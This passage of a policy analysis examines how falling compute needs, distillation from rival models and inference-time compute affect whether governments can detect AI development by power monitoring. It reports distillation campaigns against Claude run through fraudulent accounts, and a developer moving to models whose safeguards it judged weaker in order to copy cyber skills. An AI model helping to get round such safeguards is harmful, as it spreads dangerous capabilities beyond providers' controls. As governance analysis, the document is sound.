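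Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the main design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can draw directly on all the earlier words. At about 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer needed 6.3× less compute (7.9× in a later revision of the paper). For changes they hadn't tested, they added estimates from other research of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives about 60×, which leaves most of the 22,000× unexplained.

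### Two gains that grow with compute

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, using between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP (less than 10^17 for the LSTMs). The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. A Transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale almost exactly as fast as the modern one, so the growing advantage came from the basic design rather than later refinements.

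The other gain that grows with compute comes from balancing model size against data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and demonstrated this by training a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction without training new models. The correction makes little difference near 10^20 FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and nearly 10 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

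In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho puts the Transformer's advantage at 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage follows a power law, those two points determine its exponent and its value at 10^23:

exponent = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

gain at 10^23 FLOP = 26 × (10^23 / (3 × 10^16))^0.42 ≈ 14,000

That is large enough to explain most of the 22,000×, but it depends on extending the line five orders of magnitude beyond the largest Transformer in the experiments and six beyond the largest LSTM. Small changes in the starting points greatly change the result. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research group Forethought, puts the gain in the same experiments at about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and 28× at about 10^17. Those figures give an exponent of 0.33 and a gain of less than 3,000× at 10^23.

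Better tuning of LSTMs could also narrow the gap with Transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Earlier evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers improved faster with scale, and a study of translation models that found little difference between designs.

### From a total gain to a yearly rate

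Gundlach and colleagues applied their results to the largest known training runs of each year. For 2023, they put the frontier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is low because it follows a long-run trend across notable models. At that size, they estimate gains of 725× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7× from balancing model size and data, and 2.6× from everything else. Together these multiply to about 7,000× (6,930× before rounding), or 2.2× a year over the 11 years from 2012. Extending the calculation to 2025 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP gives 21,400×, again about 2.2× a year.

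Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90% of the gain by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the two changes whose benefits grow with compute. A developer who stayed at a small scale would have gained much less. Forethought compares the 21,400× gain with the gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP, which is only 155×. Counting from 2017, when the Transformer appeared, it gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months respectively, or roughly 3.5× and 1.9× a year. Spreading the 155× over 11 years instead gives 1.6× a year, so the yearly rate also depends on the starting date.

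None of these rates directly describes how quickly a follower can reproduce a capability from 2025. The leader already used a Transformer and a sensible balance of model size and data, so the follower can't save compute by adopting them. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because they assume that using experts gives a constant 2× gain.

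### Gains since the Transformer

That 2× is probably too low, and the gain probably isn't constant. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute. They predicted a gain of over 7× at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens, and a mixture-of-experts model using 0.85 billion parameters per token matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion. By the six-FLOP rule, the smaller run took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and the larger one 3.7 × 10^22, so these runs were much closer than the LSTM experiments to the sizes that matter for detection.

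Other gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives after carefully tuning each one. The best alternatives were up to 1.4× faster for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1× faster at 1.2 billion. Much of the 2× advantage that inventors had reported came from comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned old one.

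The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives another measure of progress at small scale. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100s. With the data and model size held fixed, the compute needed fell by about 1.6× a year between GPT-2's release in 2019 and 2026. Almost all the time saved since 2024 came from using fewer operations, not from running the chips more efficiently. A separate track for a model of about 350 million parameters shows similar gains. The rate calculated from the LSTM experiments is also 1.6× a year, but the match is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, where the two periods overlap, the contest implies a total gain of about 6.8× and the experiments only 2.9×. Some winning tricks may work only at the contest's scale.

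### Better data as the main source

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge offers a different explanation, that most of the gains come from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes mainly to its training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and test-style questions written by other models. Developers also pay experts to write examples, and Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each. Millidge presents this view as based on experience and gives no measurements.

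*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, similarly estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself, have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests that 6× of this saving could come from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from running the chips better and 8× from better data. The learning methods and data together give 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Byrnes chose these factors to show that such a breakdown is possible, and says he has no experience training language models.

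*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a direct test that combined seven model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public datasets from the same years, in training runs of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At the largest size, newer data cut the compute needed by 12× and newer recipes cut it by 3.7×. Using the newest of both gave a gain of about 15× over six years (1.57× a year), well short of the 44× that multiplying the two gains would suggest. The evaluations were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and the datasets contained no private expert data or systematic use of synthetic text.

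Gains from better data may also depend on scale, but these may be larger for small runs. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with raw text after enough training. The larger models could learn from poor pages without losing what they had learned from good ones. If filtering saves the most compute in small runs, the power needed to train a given capability would fall faster as that power approaches the detection threshold.

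Filtering should remain useful at the sizes that matter for detection. Mohri and colleagues project that, on a 240-trillion-token collection of web pages, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text only near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. That projection extends far beyond their experiments, and the benefit of filtering could shrink well before that point.

Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with compute both matter, and doubts that either fully explains the numbers. Better data more easily explains why models improved over the year before the February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. However, some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

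### What to expect between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

Runs in this range draw between 38 kW and 4 MW on standard terms, so satellites would probably miss many of them. If progress came mainly from rare architecture changes that mostly help large runs, the compute needed might fall by about 1.6× a year between such changes. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would still take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. If better data keeps helping runs of this size, the compute needed could fall by 10× a year, and the same capability could take 10^23 FLOP in two years.

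Observed progress in this range has been much closer to the faster rate. At 1.6× a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4's score on the Intelligence Index would have fallen only 3× in 28 months, but it fell about 150×. Neither the switch to Transformers nor the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues can explain the difference, because GPT-4 was already a Transformer and came out a year after they published the correction.

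Part of the fall may be a one-time saving from mixture-of-experts designs. The Alibaba model that outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with 11 times less compute had such a design, and Qwen2.5-72B didn't. By Tian and colleagues' estimate, that change could account for much of the 11×. Developers can make this switch only once, though they can still reduce the share of parameters used for each token. The design also helps smaller sites, since it cuts compute by about 7× at 10^22 FLOP, which is below this range.

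The studies also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary web text, while the catch-up estimates use test scores. A state looking for a dangerous skill would care about performance on particular tasks, and a secret project could choose its training data to improve that performance. This makes the data explanation more relevant to detection, even if some of the measured gain comes only from preparing models better for the tests.

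Reinforcement learning could still favour larger runs. Forethought expects it to work poorly on small models, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success. Nobody has published a clean measurement of how that effect changes with compute.

There is therefore little evidence so far that catch-up progress slows between 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP. A government that relies on a compute cap would be taking a risk if it assumed a slowdown. Forethought argues that caps would last longer, and limits on AI research would be less necessary, if most gains depended on scale. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. Gundlach and colleagues' results give some reason to think this rate is too high for pre-training progress at a fixed scale, but the record since GPT-4 suggests it is too low for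 test performance.

Millidge proposed training old and new recipes, each on both old and new data, with the same compute, which could help settle the matter. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a version of this experiment that stops at 10^19 FLOP, 10,000 times below the bottom of the range that matters here. Repeating the four combinations at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would take 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or about 130 H100s for 100 days. Tuning would require more compute but would be essential, since Wen and colleagues found that changing one setting in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe could double the training speed of a small model.

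The researchers would need to measure prediction error and performance on unfamiliar tasks, and to repeat the runs without text written by stronger models. If the gain from new recipes grew steadily from 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP and outweighed the gain from data, small runs would benefit less from future progress of the same kind. If the gain from data was larger and stayed constant or shrank as runs got larger, developers could keep moving a capability to smaller sites without slowing down.

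## How distillation lowers the compute a follower needs

A developer can also save training compute through distillation, in which an existing strong model (the teacher) answers questions and the developer trains another model (the student) to imitate the answers. The student's training run can be far too small to detect, but somebody has to train the teacher first.

### What the student learns from

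The developer starts by collecting questions or tasks. The teacher answers them, the developer usually discards answers that fail some check, and the student trains on the rest. For each word, the software calculates the student's error:

error = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

The sum covers every possible next word w, where q(w) is the probability the student gives that word and p(w) is the target. In ordinary training on raw text, the target is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. If the developer can read the teacher's probabilities, those become the target. For example, training on a web page that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital would push a model towards the mistake, while a good teacher would put nearly all the probability on Canberra.

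Often the developer has only the teacher's text and trains on it as on raw text, but the text is better. A web page about a mathematics problem may give little more than the result, while a reasoning model's answer shows every step. Distillation also avoids the many failed attempts a weak model would make during reinforcement learning.

Training the student takes about six FLOP per parameter for each word, whether a person or a model wrote it. Distillation saves compute because the student needs fewer words, or fewer parameters, to reach a given level of capability.

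### Where the teacher comes from

Leading developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). These developers have full access to the large model's output probabilities, but they had to train that model first. A secret project that used only its own models would still need one large training run.

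A follower can instead buy answers from a rival's paid service. The teacher model then runs on the rival's chips, so the electricity it uses is part of the rival's ordinary load. The follower normally gets only text, and the rival can limit what that text reveals. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes its answers less useful for training a student model (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

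Published weights remove both obstacles. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run it privately as a teacher and read all its probabilities. They can also continue training the downloaded model itself instead of training a student, which means they don't have to repeat the pre-training.

### Measured savings

An early example is DistilBERT, which Hugging Face distilled from Google's language model BERT in 2019. It kept 97% of BERT's performance on a set of language tests with 40% fewer parameters. Training took eight chips about 90 hours, or 3% of the chip-hours Facebook used to train RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same design. BERT took far less compute to train than RoBERTa, so the saving relative to DistilBERT's teacher was smaller.

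In early 2025, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach several of Alibaba's published Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The table adds the compute behind each model. The students' compute figures come from the six-FLOP rule, on the assumption that each Qwen2.5 model was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives that amount for the 72-billion-parameter version.

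| Model | Parameters used per token | Training compute, including the base model | Power for 100 days | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 MW | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 MW | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.6 MW | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
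| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.3 MW | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.06 MW | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's skill on MATH with 25 times less compute, but very little of its skill on GPQA, where guessing among four options scores 25%. Epoch AI found that students needed several times less pre-training compute than models trained without distillation to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score.

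Counting its own pre-training, the largest student took almost as much compute as its teacher. DeepSeek didn't have to do that pre-training, because Alibaba had already published the pre-trained model. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which a server with eight H100s could perform in three days while drawing 10 kW. The run would use less than a tenth of the compute at which the MIRI draft treaty would require monitoring, and half the number of chips the treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

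The evidence on broad ability is weaker. Olmo 3 outperformed the best other open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on how much distillation saved in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are worse at recalling facts.

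Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a follower's model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 2.2 MW on standard terms. It scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 147 for Grok 4 and 150 for GPT-5, both released about half a year earlier. Grok 4's training run works out to 190 MW and GPT-5's to 25 MW.

Distillation accounts for an unknown part of that difference. Moonshot had collected answers from Claude, but it also used newer methods, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Epoch AI classifies the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as "speculative". Most estimates of catch-up progress already include distilled models, so a forecast that added a separate saving for distillation would count part of that saving twice.

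### Closing a tenfold gap

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the compute can keep up with the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho doubts that the smaller companies can invent better methods faster, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and the richest companies can hire the best researchers.

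Copying the leaders' methods helps more, but it takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need three months for its own training run. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

Ho considers distillation the most plausible way for the smaller companies to keep up. He tentatively estimates that it narrows the gap by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities, but he expects distillation to reduce compute much more for narrow ones. Narrow abilities may matter more for detection, because a government could be worried about a single skill, such as finding flaws in software,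 and a project that wanted only that skill wouldn't need a model that was good at everything.

### Copying on a large scale

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

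Anthropic then counted larger numbers between May and July, with over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and over 23 million by Moonshot. It says Alibaba used the material in its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. The 3.6 family includes Qwen3.6 35B A3B, the small model that may have reached DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's level with about a fifth of the compute previously needed.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax collected perhaps 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it takes to distill R1. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them would take 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or about six H100s for 100 days. Even at this scale, distillation uses very little power, and almost all of a follower's consumption comes from pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments.

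*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, goes further. It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, which it says makes development much faster and lowers training costs. Its list of the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 is hard to reconcile with their release dates. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after R1, so those two entries can apply only to later versions of V3. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips. The scale of the copying is reasonably well documented, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much compute it saved.

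### How far followers trail

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide the best public record of followers' progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag behind the best closed models at around three months in October 2025. From January to May 2026, the average was four months.

The lag was similar at the end of the year. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared release dates and scores on an index designed to be consistent over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched a score that a public closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months,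 measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Followers seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

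Public tests probably make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, and distillation makes that easier.

It isn't clear whether the lag between closed and open models is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match an era's first leading closed model halved with each new era. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But the average lag on Epoch AI's general index rose slightly between 2025 and 2026.

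All these lags start at the leader's public release, but the leader's training run ends earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of around 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. With a 114-day delay and a four-month lag, an observer who detected the large run would have nearly eight months from the end of that run to prepare for the first open-weight equivalent.

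### What energy monitoring catches and misses

GPT-5's training run, at 25 MW, would have needed a site big enough for satellites to recognise, but Kimi K2.5's, at 2.2 MW, would not. Energy monitoring can therefore catch the first developer to reach a capability but miss others that reach it a few months later.

How much this matters depends on what governments do about the first run. If an agreement bans large runs and governments enforce it through monitoring, the ban also stops the supply of new teacher models. Followers could still learn from existing models but would have no stronger ones to copy. If the first run is legal, as all have been so far, detecting it only warns governments that followers are likely to arrive soon.

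A follower usually needs more compute than its final training run uses. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's analysis. A company that could train its model at 2 MW might therefore operate several times that much capacity. It could exceed the detection threshold if all its chips were at one site, but experiments are easy to spread over several small sites. A group that started from published weights and wanted one narrow skill could need far fewer experiments.

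### Can a student overtake its teacher?

None of the models distilled from R1 matched it on any of the three tests. A student trained only to imitate is unlikely to do better than the answers it copies, although it can combine the strengths of several teachers. This matters because if students could easily overtake their teachers, small sites could keep advancing even after a ban on large runs.

Kimi K3 is a possible exception. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. It scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because public tests are easy to train for. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out.

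Moonshot also did more than imitate other models. Ho notes that strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. This training can make a student model better than its teacher, but it needs many more chips than distillation. A ban on large runs would probably slow followers but not stop them.

### Skills outside the copied data

Anthropic reports that a provider can't keep dangerous skills from spreading just by refusing dangerous questions. In its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student model picking up general reasoning, which improves its work on almost any task. The frontier model's safeguards don't transfer to the student.

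Anthropic gives no figures for the size of this effect, and Zhipu's behaviour suggests it has limits. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu ran a separate campaign to copy cyber skills from American models, which would have been unnecessary if general reasoning were enough. Biology depends more on factual knowledge, and small distilled models are poor at recalling facts, so a student model would have to get that knowledge from its own pre-training or from published weights.

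### Withholding the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. This was an unplanned test of the effect of withholding a model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill it. Yet about five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong skills of this kind.

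Five months is within the usual range for cybersecurity, so withholding the model didn't obviously slow followers down. But GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up. It was already out by August, so if the lag Barry found runs from its release, GLM-5.3 matched models older than Mythos Preview.

Safeguards on public models seem to send followers to other models more than they stop them. Zhipu gave up copying cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's best public model, because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, where it judged the safeguards weaker. Restrictions by one company will therefore achieve little while a rival sells a similar model.

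In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. A 99% cut would have left Alibaba with about 1.5 million of its 151 million exchanges. If those were as long as MiniMax's appear to have been, they would contain 12 billion tokens, three times the number needed to distill R1. A student model might learn less from them, because R1's answers include its full reasoning and Claude's now include only a summary.

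It is too early to see whether the new defences have affected the lag, because the models released in late 2026 had probably finished most of their training before the defences were in place. The defences also can't protect models whose weights are already public. A follower can now start from Kimi K3.1 Pro without sending any requests to an American company.

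## What inference-time compute does to the power footprint

A developer can also train a smaller model and make up for its size by using more compute each time the model answers. Inference-time compute moves part of the power demand from training to later use. The training run becomes harder to detect, but heavy use of the model may draw enough power to be detected.

### How a finished model gains capability

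A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about two FLOP for every parameter the model uses. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 100 times as much compute as an answer of 100 tokens. The extra tokens help if the model uses them to break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach, as reasoning models do.

Another method is to let the model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. Someone still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones, so the method works best when a program can check the results, as with code or formal proofs. Several copies of a model can also work as agents on a larger task, each doing one part and reviewing the others'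 work.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how large the effect can be. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) gives the program's rating as 3,055 when the network chose moves directly and 5,185 when it also searched through possible continuations. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. However, Go has clear rules and a clear winner, which makes searching much easier than in most real work.

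Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains a language model to use the extra tokens, so it can keep making progress over much longer stretches of text.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that reasoning improved test scores about as much as a 10× increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to estimate how much compute such a model would have needed to match the reasoning model o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times what GPT-4o used. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the non-reasoning ones.

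Only part of this gain comes from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI compared both modes with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, or roughly 3× each for a total gain of 10×. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain because it had little data and had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. About 10% of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no gain.

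In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) measured the exchange rate more directly by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained on about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained on about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25×, but the two token counts differ by only 14×. Both ratios fall within the 10× to 100× range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI in 2023.

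Counting tokens overstates the extra compute, because a smaller model uses fewer parameters for each token. In Vladimir Nesov's forum analysis *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, parameters grow with the square root of training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would use about a third of the parameters, so 14 to 25 times as many tokens would take only 5 to 8 times as much compute.

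Newer models may need less training compute without using more compute at inference. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with one-eleventh of the training compute. It generated seven times as much text but used about 24 times fewer parameters for each token, so its answers took about a third as much compute.

The trade-off between training and inference compute also has limits. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any token budget. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise describes the trade-off as holding only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

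The limit depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. From the same proportional increase in tokens, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but gained less on tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools. Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models tended to have the advantage on harder tests, so a small model may fall short on the tasks that worry governments most. However, the public data cover mainly science and mathematics, and don't show what a small model could achieve with many attempts and a good way of choosing between them.

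### Training runs shrank, then grew again

Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning grew tenfold every four months starting in late 2024. At that rate, it would go from about 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months, and further growth would require much larger runs overall. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, released in July 2025.

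While post-training was still cheap, developers could improve a model without a larger pre-training run. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance after only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time. Under pressure from rivals, it chose a smaller model for GPT-5.

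GPT-5's final training run was smaller than its predecessor's, but OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An observer watching the company's data centers would have seen growth.

Other developers also limited their training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, which corresponds to under 24 MW on standard terms. Epoch AI expected this to end and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

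A year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the product of its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which come in racks of 72, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports. Nesov puts each rack at 140 kW, so 100,000 chips would draw about 190 MW, or 250 MW with cooling and other overhead. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision, 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published the run's length or total compute.

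OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning but does not report how OpenAI divided the compute between them. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for what comes next. If those chips were the same type, they would draw about 1,000 MW.

Other evidence points to a return to large runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at its Abilene site on the same generation of chips, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Training at that scale would draw 490 MW on standard terms, though newer chips would need somewhat less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in frontier training compute at 5× a year since 2020. Inference-time compute therefore hasn't made the largest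 runs hard to detect, but it can help a follower keep its training runs small.

### The power of training and use compared

Suppose one developer trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP, and another trains a small model with 10^25 FLOP. The small model can do the same work, but it needs ten times as much compute per answer, slightly more than the measured exchange rate between training and inference compute implies. Under standard assumptions, the large training run draws 38 MW and the small one draws 4 MW. Satellites would probably detect the first site but could easily miss the second.

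To estimate the power of use, assume that the large model uses 400 billion parameters per token and writes 60 tokens a second, which Nesov considers a practical speed for the largest models. Each token then takes 8 × 10^11 FLOP. Chips that generate text spend much of their time reading the model from memory, so assume a utilisation of 10% instead of 40%:

power per copy = (60 × 8 × 10^11) / (990 × 10^12 × 0.1) × 1.3 kW ≈ 0.63 kW

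The small model needs 6.3 kW to work at the same pace. For a public service, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with roughly half of its compute that year used to serve around a billion people. That is about 1 watt per user, which the table uses as the large model's power requirement.

| Activity | Large model | Small model |
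|---|---|---|
| Training for 100 days | 38 MW | 4 MW |
| One task at a time | 0.6 kW | 6 kW |
| 1,000 copies running continuously | 0.6 MW | 6 MW |
| Public service with 100 million users | 95 MW | 950 MW |

The figures for a single task are shares of a busy server's power. The chips have to hold the whole model in memory, so running even one task would take at least one or two eight-chip servers, drawing 10 to 20 kW. At larger scales, newer hardware would reduce the power considerably. By Nesov's figures, Blackwell chips at 4-bit precision can do about five times as many operations per joule as H100s at 16-bit precision.

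Ten megawatts can run about 1,600 copies of the small model or 16,000 of the large one. Training the small model instead of the large one saves 82,000 megawatt-hours. Running 1,000 copies would use up that saving in about 20 months, and the public service would do so in four days. A company with many customers therefore has a good reason to train the larger model, while a secret project with a few hundred copies does not.

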